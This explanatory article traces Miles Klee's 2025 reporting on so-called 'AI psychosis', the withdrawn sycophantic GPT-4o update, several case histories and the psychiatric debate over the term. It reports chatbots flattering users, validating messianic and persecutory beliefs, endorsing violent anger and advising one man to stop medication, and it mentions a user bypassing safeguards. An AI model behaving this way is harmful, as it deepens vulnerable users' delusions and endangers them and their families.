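# Miles Klee's reporting and the debate over "AI psychosis"

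## What Miles Klee reported in 2025

Miles Klee is a Los Angeles journalist and fiction writer who covers internet culture, and he came to this subject through online forums rather than medicine. On 4 May 2025 *Rolling Stone*, where he was then a culture writer, published his article "People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies". In it, people described spouses and partners who had started using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had come to believe that they were prophets, or that the software was alive, or that it was God. Over the following months "AI psychosis" became the popular name for such cases, though it is not a diagnosis. The magazine had published three follow-up stories by November. Klee has since moved to WIRED. *Wired hires Klee as senior writer* (Roush, 2026) reprints the memo in which the magazine's executive editor introduced him to the staff as a reporter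 on the "weird, unexpected, and inexplicable corners of the internet".

A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech. The ones in these stories run on large language models, which generate a statistically plausible continuation of what the user has typed, with no guarantee that it is true. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought or speech. Klee came to prefer "delusions" for what he was hearing about, as he explained later that year on the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*.

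### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The May article probably drew some of its attention because sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, had been in the news all week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the 27th staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

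The problem came from how OpenAI tunes its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Trials with a few users went well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

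Klee drew the connection in his article, noting that a user of the social network X had easily got GPT-4o to validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." But the withdrawn version was live for less than a week, and the changes Klee's interviewees described took weeks or had begun long before, so the update can't have started most of them. It is better read as an extreme case of something the models already did. Nate Sharadin, a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, likewise told Klee that sycophancy had long been a problem, because training on human feedback can reward answers that match a user's beliefs over answers that match the facts.

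### The article of 4 May

The article grew out of a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", started by a 27-year-old teacher whose partner believed that ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. She had read his chat logs and found messages that addressed him as if he were the next messiah. Mind Matters' *AI "friends" promote disturbing delusions in vulnerable users* quotes Klee's account of the replies, in which other users described relatives who thought the software had chosen them for a sacred mission or that they had brought it to life.

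The teacher spoke to Klee anonymously. In an excerpt on the data-visualisation site FlowingData, she said that her partner of seven years had changed within four or five weeks. He began by using ChatGPT to organise his day, but soon trusted it over her. He cried as he read her its messages, which called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". He told her that he had made his AI self-aware and that it was teaching him to talk to God. At other times he said that the chatbot was God, and eventually that he was God himself. He warned that he would have to leave her unless she used ChatGPT too, because he was growing so quickly that they would no longer be compatible.

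The other main account came from a 41-year-old mother and nonprofit worker called Kat. She and her husband had both had long marriages before, and Klee told KQED that they had agreed at the outset to base this one on facts and reason. Her husband started using a chatbot around 2023, at first to compose messages to her, and then spent more and more time asking it philosophical questions. He came to believe that he could save the universe. The couple separated. According to Tangermann's retelling in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, he brought up a conspiracy theory about soap on food at a courthouse meeting during the divorce in early 2025 and said that he was under surveillance. When they last spoke in person, he made her turn off her phone before he would talk about the secrets he had learned. After that, she cut off contact.

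Klee also interviewed a man about his own experience. The man had a history of mental-health trouble and had been using ChatGPT for coding when the exchanges turned mystical. "Is this real?" he wondered. "Or am I delusional?" A delusion is by definition a fixed belief, and someone who can still ask that question does not hold the belief that firmly, or not yet. His doubt sets him apart from the two men described by their partners, who were frightened by the men's certainty.

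Two experts offered Klee explanations. Sharadin speculated that people already prone to psychological problems, including grandiose delusions, now had an "always-on, human-level conversational partner" with whom to share the experience. Erin Westgate, a psychologist at the University of Florida, said that people want to make sense of their lives and that "explanations are powerful, even if they're wrong." Tangermann compared the process to talk therapy without a counsellor to keep the client's story grounded in reality.

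Sharadin's and Westgate's explanations could both be right, but they differ on who is at risk. In Sharadin's account, the people affected already had a predisposition to psychosis, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed it. Such a predisposition could come from family history, earlier illness, sleep loss or drugs. Westgate described a need that nearly everyone has. Telling which explanation applies would require the medical histories of people like Kat's husband, and an interview with a former wife is not a reliable source for them.

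### Alex Taylor

The next story concerned Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Police shot and killed him on 25 April 2025. *The New York Times* reported the case first, and *Rolling Stone* then published an investigation that drew on transcripts of his conversations and interviews with his father, Kent Taylor. Al-Sibai's retelling, *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, credits the magazine but names no writer, so it is safer to attribute the investigation to *Rolling Stone* than to Klee.

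According to his father, Taylor had used ChatGPT without difficulty until early 2025, when he turned to it for help with a dystopian novel about AI. He gave up the novel and began using several companies' chatbots to try to create an AI that would mimic the human soul. He named one persona Juliet and came to regard her as his lover. In mid-April, messages in Juliet's voice described her own killing and called for revenge. "He was inconsolable," Kent Taylor told the local television station WPTV in *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*. Taylor decided that OpenAI was responsible and began to write about violence against its executives. Some of ChatGPT's replies in the transcripts endorsed his anger.

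On 25 April Taylor's father, Kent, told him the chatbot was only echoing his own thinking. Taylor hit him, and Kent called the police and told them about his son's mental illness. Officers shot Taylor when he ran at them with a knife. The police chief says the shooting was justified and his officers had no time for a less lethal response. Kent Taylor says the department sent no crisis team and treated a mental-health emergency as a tactical problem.

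The evidence here is better than in May because it includes a written record of what the chatbot generated and a named witness to the events. But Taylor had stopped taking his psychiatric medication without his father's knowledge, which is a strong alternative explanation for the crisis. He had also bypassed some of the software's safeguards, so the replies he received are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would have seen. The withdrawn update does not explain the crisis, because Taylor was already mourning Juliet about a week before its release was completed, which was the day he died. OpenAI told *Rolling Stone* that it was seeing more people form bonds with ChatGPT and that the stakes were higher for vulnerable users.

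### Jon Ganz

Jon Ganz, 49, lived in Richmond, Virginia, and installed electronic systems in car washes. He disappeared in Missouri on the night of 5 April 2025. Klee's long account of the case appeared in October, and Rolling Stone India republished it as *He Grew Obsessed With an AI Chatbot* (2025). It is the best documented of the four stories. Klee told KQED that Ganz's wife, Rachel, had contacted him. In that interview he said the chatbot was ChatGPT, but the chat logs in the article come from Google's Gemini.

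In 1995, at 19, Ganz killed his father and seriously injured his mother during what Rachel describes as a bad LSD trip. During his 25 years in prison, he gave up drugs and married Rachel. He was released in April 2020. Rachel says he never had a psychiatric diagnosis.

He started using Gemini on 23 March 2025, and the early conversations, about business prospects, diet and how he might give something back, looked harmless. Within two weeks he was looking for a cure for cancer, telling friends that mathematics had been wrong about the number zero, and trying to make the AI conscious. In the logs he is "Master Builder" and Gemini is "The Creator". When he wrote that he loved the chatbot, it generated "I love you deeply, too." He had also asked to see the model's intermediate reasoning. One passage of it described his request as "fundamentally impossible for me" and then moved on to how the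 model might approximate what he wanted.

On 2 April the couple set off for Springfield, Missouri, to look for a new home. Ganz was sleeping little and had been using more cannabis. The timestamps show that he spent the first night of the journey talking to Gemini, and he stayed up using it again on the second. On the morning of 5 April he told Rachel that the chatbot had warned him of an extreme storm. There were storms and floods in Missouri that weekend, but Ganz expected something on a biblical scale. He asked a charter company for a bus for "40 days and 40 nights", and Gemini produced a 40-day itinerary through the high mountains of Colorado. He then drove off to rescue relatives, although they were not in danger.

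That evening, sheriff's deputies met him in Thomasville, where his car had gotten stuck in the mud. They called a tow truck and directed him to a town with a motel. The sheriff says the deputies did not find him confused. Rachel has seen the body-camera footage and disagrees. The next morning, she learned that officers had found the car near the flooded Eleven Point River, with his wallet, phone and shoes inside. By October, searches with drones, dogs and boats had found no trace of him.

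*Rolling Stone* reviewed the chat logs and a video, and interviewed Ganz's wife and mother, an old school friend, a former colleague, the bus salesman and the sheriff. These sources suggest the story is more complicated than a healthy man losing his mind within a fortnight of opening a chatbot. In late March Ganz sent Gemini 2,300 words about his "revelations". He wrote that he had gone into a "trance-like, manic state" in which he stopped washing, eating and drinking water. Rachel thinks this happened around December 2024 and January 2025, some two months before he first used Gemini. If she has the dates right, the chatbot did not start the trouble. But it responded to his account with praise, calling his story "incredibly compelling" and using his own word, "transformation", for what sounds like an untreated episode of illness.

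A Google spokesperson told the magazine that Gemini is trained to recommend professional guidance when users ask about health. Derrick Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, suggested that chatbots could nudge people to stop chatting late at night.

### The "spiral" groups

The November story, which Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* (2025) credits to Klee, shifted the focus from individuals to groups. Earlier in 2025 a software engineer, Adele Lopez, had published research on the forum LessWrong about people on Reddit and Discord whose chatbots all seemed to arrive at the same mystical vocabulary of "recursion", "resonance", "lattice" and, above all, the spiral. She called the pattern Spiralism. Participants give themselves titles such as "flamekeeper". One described walking between realms and believes he meets real beings in his chats.

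The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* reports that Hansen, one of Klee's interviewees, could explain why supposedly personal conversations converge without assuming a hidden intelligence. In Hansen's account, a user and a chatbot together work out a piece of text that reproduces the same personality when pasted into another chatbot. The user posts it, others try it, and some of them post in turn. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* summarises Lopez's findings that the pattern began before the April update, perhaps when ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier chats, and that GPT-4o was the only model in which such personas appeared spontaneously. Lopez rejected the word "cult". She told the magazine that the AI systems were not coordinating anything and that people were organising themselves around what the chatbots produced.

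The teacher's partner may have met the same vocabulary months earlier, since "spiral" also appears in his "spiral starchild", but one shared word is weak evidence. The story drew on public posts, Lopez's collection and interviews, which contain little about anyone's psychiatric history. Belonging to such a group is not in itself a sign of illness. The movement may also have been smaller than its volume of text suggested. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which summarises later reporting by *The Verge*, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no response.

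### How far the method reaches

Klee found people through a thread that invited stories like the first one, or they contacted him. Finding people this way can show that something is happening, but not how often. Most of the accounts come from relatives, who can compare a person with his former self and roughly date the change. But they are also describing a relationship that has broken down or is about to, and when they are anonymous, other reporters can't ask the person they describe for his version.

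No clinician examined any of these people for the articles. Westgate and Hull commented on what a reporter had gathered, and apart from Taylor's earlier diagnoses, it was relatives or journalists who judged that somebody was delusional. They may well be right, since a person without medical training can reasonably doubt a man's claim to be God. But their judgements leave out sleep, drugs, previous episodes and illness in the family, which a psychiatrist would ask about next.

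Chat logs fill some of that gap. They record what was said and when, and they can show whether an idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. The timestamps on Ganz's chats show that he was up all night with Gemini shortly before he vanished. They don't show whether the chatbot kept him awake or he reached for his phone because he already couldn't sleep, which a doctor might have found out by talking to him.

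## How the press, psychiatrists and online communities took up the stories

The worry that a chatbot might feed a delusion is older than Klee's article. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was relying on a "gut feeling" from trying ChatGPT, as he later described it in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and had no cases. As *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his argument, talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, but the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this dissonance could set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas. He illustrated the risk with invented patients, including one who believed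 that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot and another who believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

Klee's article grew out of a Reddit thread rather than Østergaard's editorial, so the likeness between Østergaard's imaginary patients and Klee's interviewees gives the editorial some support. That support is weaker because persecution and grandeur are common themes of delusions anyway.

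### The press, May to August 2025

The first outlets to pick up the May article mostly repeated it. FlowingData ran its excerpt on 7 May. The same month, the online magazine Futurism published Tangermann's retelling, which misattributed some of the quotations. Tangermann has Kat, the 41-year-old divorced woman, describe a husband who cried over messages calling him a "spiral starchild" and "river walker". In the FlowingData excerpt, which reproduces Klee's own paragraph, the teacher says this about her partner, so Tangermann's version merges two men into one. Tangermann also wrote that ChatGPT might be driving "countless" users into psychosis, although Klee's evidence was a thread and a handful of interviews.

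People later cited retellings like this one as evidence. When the Substack writer whitneyafoster asked an online commenter to support the claim that ChatGPT was "proven to exacerbate psychosis", the commenter offered Tangermann's article, which the writer traced back to *Rolling Stone*. *AI-induced psychosis* (Basile, 2026), a January 2026 explainer on a news site for physicians, opened with the *Rolling Stone* article, describing it as the story of a marriage that unravelled "due to one man's excessive use of AI chatbots". Klee had reported on several people, and one spouse's account can't establish what ended a marriage.

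Tangermann's article also invited readers to write in about their own experiences. On 10 June Futurism published an investigation by Maggie Harrison Dupré, who had reviewed transcripts in which ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could access CIA documents by telepathy. Her second investigation, published on 28 June, was about people who had been jailed or involuntarily committed to psychiatric hospitals. Reporters can check commitments and arrests against official records, which they can't do with a quarrel between spouses.

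Between the two, on 13 June, *The New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling". Hill wrote about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had emerged from his delusions and could describe them himself. Torres had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. As Dolan recounts it, the chatbot called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and told him he could fly if he believed it completely. He was spending up to 16 hours a day talking to it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety that tabulates such cases, adds that the chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut his social ties.

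Futurism had certainly read Klee by June. Hill's article in the *Times* came out almost six weeks after his, but she may well have started work on it before 4 May, so the dates don't show whether he influenced her. Her article also reported the death of Alex Taylor before *Rolling Stone* investigated it, so any influence in the coverage of that case ran from the *Times* to Klee's magazine.

On 23 July, Wilkins (2025) reported in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that technology executives and investors were speaking out after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a breakdown. Three days earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had published Julie Jargon's profile of Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man who came to believe he had made a major scientific discovery. He had no earlier psychiatric episodes, according to *Lost in Delusion*, but he was severely short of sleep,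 his conversation with a chatbot ran to more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, and he went into hospital repeatedly.

According to the headline on Irwin's story, ChatGPT had "admitted" making his delusions worse. This admission is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some questions make a confession the most plausible reply. Østergaard described getting one too in an editorial on mania, *Chatbots and delusions* (2025). He pretended to ChatGPT that he was in an elated, mildly manic state, then revealed that he had been trying to prove chatbots risky. ChatGPT agreed at length and congratulated him on his success, which he interpreted as more sycophancy.

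The *Journal*'s next story, on 7 August, used a better source, ChatGPT conversations that were publicly indexed online. According to the paper's own account in the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the reporter Sam Schechner had heard that a very large number of these conversations were public, and the data reporter Sam Kessler helped him find and collect them. In the logs, chatbots reinforced users' beliefs about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific breakthroughs. Nobody had to contact a journalist for these conversations to come to light, which removes one of the weaknesses of Klee's method. The paper concluded that the cases were not isolated. But public logs come without medical histories, and readers can't tell from them whether a user held the belief before the conversation began.

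According to the same account, a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, tipped off Jargon about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after posting long exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called "Bobby". Her coverage of that case brought her a tip about Jonathan Gavalas, who fell in love with a Gemini persona and later killed himself. The account does not mention Klee. The *Journal* traces its interest to the years that Jargon and Schechner had spent covering the harms of social media.

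### Psychiatrists respond

Klee's influence is easiest to show among psychiatrists, because some of them cited him. Joe Pierre, of the University of California, San Francisco, had written in 2016 that the internet could worsen delusions by connecting people with fringe beliefs. On 2 July 2025 he published a column in Psychology Today, *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025). He began with Østergaard's 2023 speculations, which he called prescient, and offered the *Rolling Stone* article as his first evidence, followed by the pieces in Futurism and the *Times*. A month later Hart (2025) linked to the same three publications in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, an explainer for *Time*. Hart noted that much of what was known came from anecdotes or media coverage. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told him that some in the field still dismissed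 the idea as scaremongering.

Østergaard's second editorial on delusions, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), had the subtitle "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". The journal received it on 24 July and accepted it two days later. According to Dolan, Østergaard wrote that users, relatives and journalists had been sending him accounts of long chat sessions that turned unusual ideas into convictions. Views of the 2023 editorial had risen from about 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Klee's article alone can't explain the increase, since OpenAI had withdrawn its update days before the article appeared and the Futurism and *Times* investigations followed in June.

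The letters may be better evidence than the readership figures. Østergaard says they started after the 2023 editorial, so some probably predate the press coverage, and their writers could not have modelled their accounts on it. But a letter is weaker evidence than a clinical examination. To get the field beyond "stories from the press", Østergaard asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," he told his university, but he called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody had tested it. Aarhus University illustrated his appeal with the press accounts of Soelberg and Taylor, and dated the *Rolling Stone* report on Taylor to June 2024, ten months before Taylor died.

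Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published the kind of case report Østergaard had asked for. *“You’re Not Crazy”* describes a 26-year-old woman who became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The researchers had her chat logs, her psychiatric history and her response to medication, none of which Klee could have obtained from a worried partner. They cited six press stories as earlier accounts of the phenomenon, with Klee's first. They also wrote that some reporters claimed to show delusions in people with no psychiatric disorder, citing four of the six stories but not Klee's. They allowed that the coverage might partly be a "moral panic" about a new technology.

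The coverage also reached professional education. In *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, a podcast that earns psychiatrists continuing-education credit, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues introduced the subject through recent media reports. By September 2026 the popular name was in the headline of a professional magazine feature, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026).

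### Press stories as clinical data

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues used news stories as cases in their preprint *Delusions by design?* Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, reports that they took 17 detailed cases from articles published between April and June 2025 and sorted them by theme. Some people believed that they had a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, others that the AI was sentient or divine, and others that it loved them. In several cases, the person began with everyday tasks, moved on to personal or philosophical questions, and became fixated. The researchers conceded that they could not tell which of these people had already been at risk of psychosis.

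Klee's May article falls within those dates, and its subjects would fit the first two themes, but it is less certain whether the article supplied any of the cases. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract, cites Hill and Dupré but not Klee. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) does cite his article, in support of the point that a recognised name might help doctors to spot such cases.

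Newspapers and magazines then reported the review. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* described a growing number of media reports and said that researchers at King's College London had examined 17 of them. This is accurate, but the researchers had read the journalists' accounts without independently confirming them, which readers could easily miss. If a reporter interviews a man's wife, a psychiatrist includes the interview in a review, and a magazine reports the review, the man appears in three publications even though no one since the first reporter has learned anything new about him.

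Medical authors also cited in a circle. Østergaard wrote in *Chatbots and delusions* that case reports had since "substantiated" his 2023 concern, citing Morrin's preprint for those reports. In October 2025 the German author Augustin wrote in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* that American media reports confirmed Østergaard's hypothesis, citing Østergaard's second editorial. Augustin took his main example, Soelberg, from the *Journal*. That newspaper account did add useful new evidence, because the psychiatrist Keith Sakata had read Soelberg's chat transcripts and described a typical course of psychosis, with ideas of persecution and religious delusions.

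*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, presented as a synthesis of cases, also miscounts them. Its numbered table includes a commentary letter about people at risk of psychosis in general as "Case 21" and a review article as "Case 22", though neither is a patient. A philosophical paper, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), is more careful. It uses Morrin's list to argue that bizarre delusions about conscious chatbots "may exist", and acknowledges how few cases clinicians have documented. Press stories can support that claim, since a few well-attested examples are enough to show that such delusions are possible.

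In the summer of 2025 there was little to review besides media reports. Pierre and his colleagues knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about a man whose psychosis came from sodium bromide poisoning after he took the compound on a chatbot's suggestion. Before Morrin turned to the media reports, he and a colleague had already noticed patients whose chatbots validated their delusions, according to a passage from *The Guardian* quoted by Slashdot. The number of media reports had grown to 20 by the time *The Lancet Psychiatry* published the review in March 2026, according to DIGIT.

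More reports of the same kind don't correct for selection bias. Au Yeung and his co-authors, including Morrin, point out that dramatic cases are more likely to reach a journalist, and that nobody has figures for the heavy users who come to no harm. Morrin's three themes may therefore reflect what chatbots do to vulnerable people, what editors find worth printing, or both. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Spill that what emergency departments and outpatient clinics were seeing "seems very different" from the press picture. Hospital records avoid this reliance on the press, and Østergaard's team has since searched those of nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

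### Forums and support groups

Klee's first story came from Reddit, and his November story drew on another online community, LessWrong, for Adele Lopez's research on "spiral" personas. Brinsa describes thousands of conversations in which users wrote of a mystical force connected with consciousness, hidden physics and AI rights, and of a duty to spread the word. Some started newsletters or websites, wrote books or built custom chatbots. Lopez dates the pattern to before Klee's first article, which would mean the press didn't create it.

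Some of these users seemed to be writing for the datasets used to train future models. If developers train on such text, later models could produce the vocabulary unprompted. It would then be harder to tell whether two people who talk about spirals have read the same posts or used the same chatbot.

The Human Line Project, a support group, also began on Reddit. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report, describes its history. A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and six of their accounts involved a death or a hospital stay. He had chosen these people because of what they had posted, so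 the proportion can't be generalized to all chatbot users, but it explains why he thought the matter urgent.

The group later moved to the chat platform Discord and now has about 200 members, some recovering from their own delusions and others there because of a relative's or partner's. Its moderators say it does not replace professional treatment. Dex, a co-founder, saw his marriage end after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He says the hardest encounters are between families and people who have only recently stopped believing their delusions and still speak of their chatbot with reverence.

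The moderators also invited reporters and researchers to meet members who wanted to talk. This is a sensible way to reach people who are otherwise hard to find, but journalists and researchers may end up relying on the same few witnesses. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto and another founding member, had believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He told his story to *The New York Times* in the summer of 2025, sued OpenAI that November, and later spoke to NPR. A study that gathers cases from both journalism and legal filings, as *Lost in Delusion* does, has to avoid counting him twice.

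James, a man in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and was still trying to rescue it when he read about Brooks in the *Times*. "Oh my God, this is what happened to me," he remembers thinking a few paragraphs in. He contacted the group and is now one of its moderators. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may come to interpret their experiences through a label they first met online. The article seems to have helped James give up the belief that ChatGPT needed rescuing, but he has since had a year to compare his experience with Brooks's, which may have shaped the account he gives interviewers now.

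## Is "psychosis" the right word?

The Reddit thread that led to Klee's first article was titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". *Rolling Stone* used "spiritual fantasies" in its headline instead. Later that year, Klee told KQED that a psychiatrist he had interviewed thought "psychosis" was not totally accurate. "It's delusions," Klee said, adding that delusions can be part of psychosis and are for some of these people.

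### The argument from symptoms

Several clinicians made the same objection to the word in the summer of 2025. Psychosis covers more than delusions, but the people in the reports seem to have few other symptoms, so calling them psychotic goes beyond what anyone has observed.

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Hart that August that the word may be a misnomer, because "we're talking about predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis." Hart's September article for WIRED was titled "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All". Morrin told Scientific American that his 17 cases from press reports showed clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations, disordered thought or other symptoms of a more chronic illness such as schizophrenia. He has since proposed the name "AI-associated delusions", according to DIGIT.

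Morrin's observations depended on what reporters had written down. A wife will notice that her husband thinks he is a prophet, but she may not know whether he hears a voice when his phone is off, and his chat log won't show it unless he mentions it. Disorganised speech can also easily go unreported, because journalists tend to quote the sentences that make sense.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the definition. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarises the current edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as defining psychosis by "one or more" core symptoms (delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech). *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026), a philosophical paper that makes the fullest case against the popular name, says that the main manuals usually list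 the features of psychosis without defining it. Neither account requires a person to have several symptoms, so "psychosis" is a broad but not incorrect word for somebody who has only delusions.

Klee also told KQED that these things were happening to people with no diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related condition. That does not rule out the word "psychosis", because many people have no such diagnosis when they first become psychotic, which doctors call first-episode psychosis.

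Derrick Hull, the psychologist who spoke to *Rolling Stone* about Ganz, made a different argument, based on how quickly the beliefs can disappear. Landymore's *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder* reports his example of a man who thought that he and ChatGPT had founded a new field of "temporal" mathematics. When the man asked Gemini to review the theory, it described his work as a convincing but false narrative of the kind language models can produce. His certainty collapsed at once. Hull said insight doesn't come and go that fast in schizophrenia.

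Hull proposed "AI delusions" as the better name, but his example counts against that one too, because delusions are fixed beliefs and the man changed his mind after one message. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Folie à Machine*, a psychiatry resident pointed out that psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for something between an ordinary belief and a delusion. A person holds such an idea deeply and out of proportion to the evidence. Some of the people in the press stories may never have gone beyond overvalued ideas.

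### What defenders of the name reply

Some patients do have symptoms other than delusions. Keith Sakata, the San Francisco psychiatrist who read Soelberg's transcripts, reported treating 12 people in 2025 whose illness was tied to long chatbot use. According to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*, they showed disorganised thinking and hallucinations as well as delusions. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Sakata and Morrin could both be right about the people they studied, because Sakata's patients were ill enough to reach a psychiatrist, while Morrin's cases came from press reports and didn't have to be that severe.

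*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) argues that even the cases reported in the press go beyond delusional disorder, in which a person has delusions but often functions well otherwise. It cites bizarre beliefs, dramatic changes in behaviour, social withdrawal and possible avolition (loss of motivation), and concludes that the cases more closely resemble schizophrenia, although hallucinations are uncommon. The disruption to people's lives is well documented. The avolition is doubtful, because someone who stays up all night typing messages about a mission to save the universe does not lack motivation, and withdrawal from family may only reflect the time spent with the chatbot.

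Another, more practical defence is that people understand the name. Landymore argues that a slight misnomer is acceptable if it draws attention to a danger that researchers have barely studied. The name may also help families, since the Reddit thread with the word in its title brought together strangers with similar stories. But meeting others online is different from getting medical help, and the word could also discourage people from seeking it. Nielsen and Osler worry that users who fear the label will hide their experiences from the relatives and clinicians best placed to notice trouble.

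Strangers also apply the word "psychosis" freely. KQED described a woman named Kendra, whose TikTok videos about her psychiatrist drew hundreds of thousands of viewers a day in the summer of 2025. Her chatbots called her "the Oracle". She has denied being in psychosis. Other people built an audience by reacting to her videos. Klee thought many viewers enjoyed feeling that the same thing could never happen to them.

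Some authors keep the name but restrict its meaning. Hudon and Stip use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and say that they are not proposing a new syndrome. A podcast from the American Psychiatric Association, however, presents a preliminary proposal by the psychiatrist Adrian Preda for a new clinical syndrome, "AI-induced psychosis" (AIP). Readers can easily mistake an abbreviated label like this for a diagnosis.

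Nielsen and Osler object to that step more than to the missing hallucinations. A 2025 definition by Au Yeung and others covers any psychiatric symptoms that appear or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. Nielsen and Osler point out that this would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after such use, although such a person usually knows the worry is excessive and has not lost touch with reality.

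They also doubt that people whose delusions share a subject have the same illness. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatments. The same could be true of people who believe that a chatbot is alive. Delusions have long involved new machines. In 1810 John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was influencing him.

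### Taylor and Kat's former husband

Alex Taylor had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, either of which can involve psychosis, so the word fits him better than anyone else in the *Rolling Stone* stories. It is harder to say which illness was active in April 2025, and the term "AI psychosis" doesn't distinguish between them. Jutla and colleagues cite Klee in their account of the case but mention only the schizophrenia.

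Not everything Taylor felt was necessarily a symptom. Many users fall in love with a chatbot persona, and some grieve when an update changes it. Nielsen and Osler compare this grief to mourning a film character and warn against treating it as illness, since companies design these products to produce attachment. Taylor's grief for Juliet could have been similar. His conviction that OpenAI had killed her and his plans for revenge are much stronger evidence of a break with reality. The term "AI-associated delusions" would accurately describe those beliefs, but it omits that he had a psychotic disorder and had stopped taking his medication.

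By contrast, Kat's former husband had no reported diagnosis, and she described beliefs rather than hallucinations or confused speech. If he was as certain as she said that he could save the universe and that people were watching him, those beliefs were delusions, and under the DSM's "one or more" rule they could be enough for psychosis. A psychiatrist would first want to know whether he could doubt them at all. His theory about soap on food is weaker evidence, because people pick up conspiracy theories from one another without being ill. Based on Kat's account, Morrin's term fits him best.

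### When other people share the belief

Most outsiders would find the beliefs of people in the "spiral" groups as strange as anything Kat heard, but psychiatrists don't diagnose a delusion by strangeness alone. The DSM's glossary excludes from its definition of delusion any belief that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith. Without that exclusion, a doctor who thought a religion false would have to call its believers deluded.

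The rule has a better justification than tact. Someone who learns a doctrine from a congregation acquires it as people acquire most of their beliefs, by trusting others. He can usually explain it to an outsider and knows that outsiders reject it. A man with a religious delusion often alarms his own congregation, because he has gone from believing in a messiah to believing that he is the messiah. Nielsen and Osler describe psychosis as estrangement from the shared world, combined with an inability to step back from one's own perspective. Neither counting symptoms nor checking whether a belief is true will detect this.

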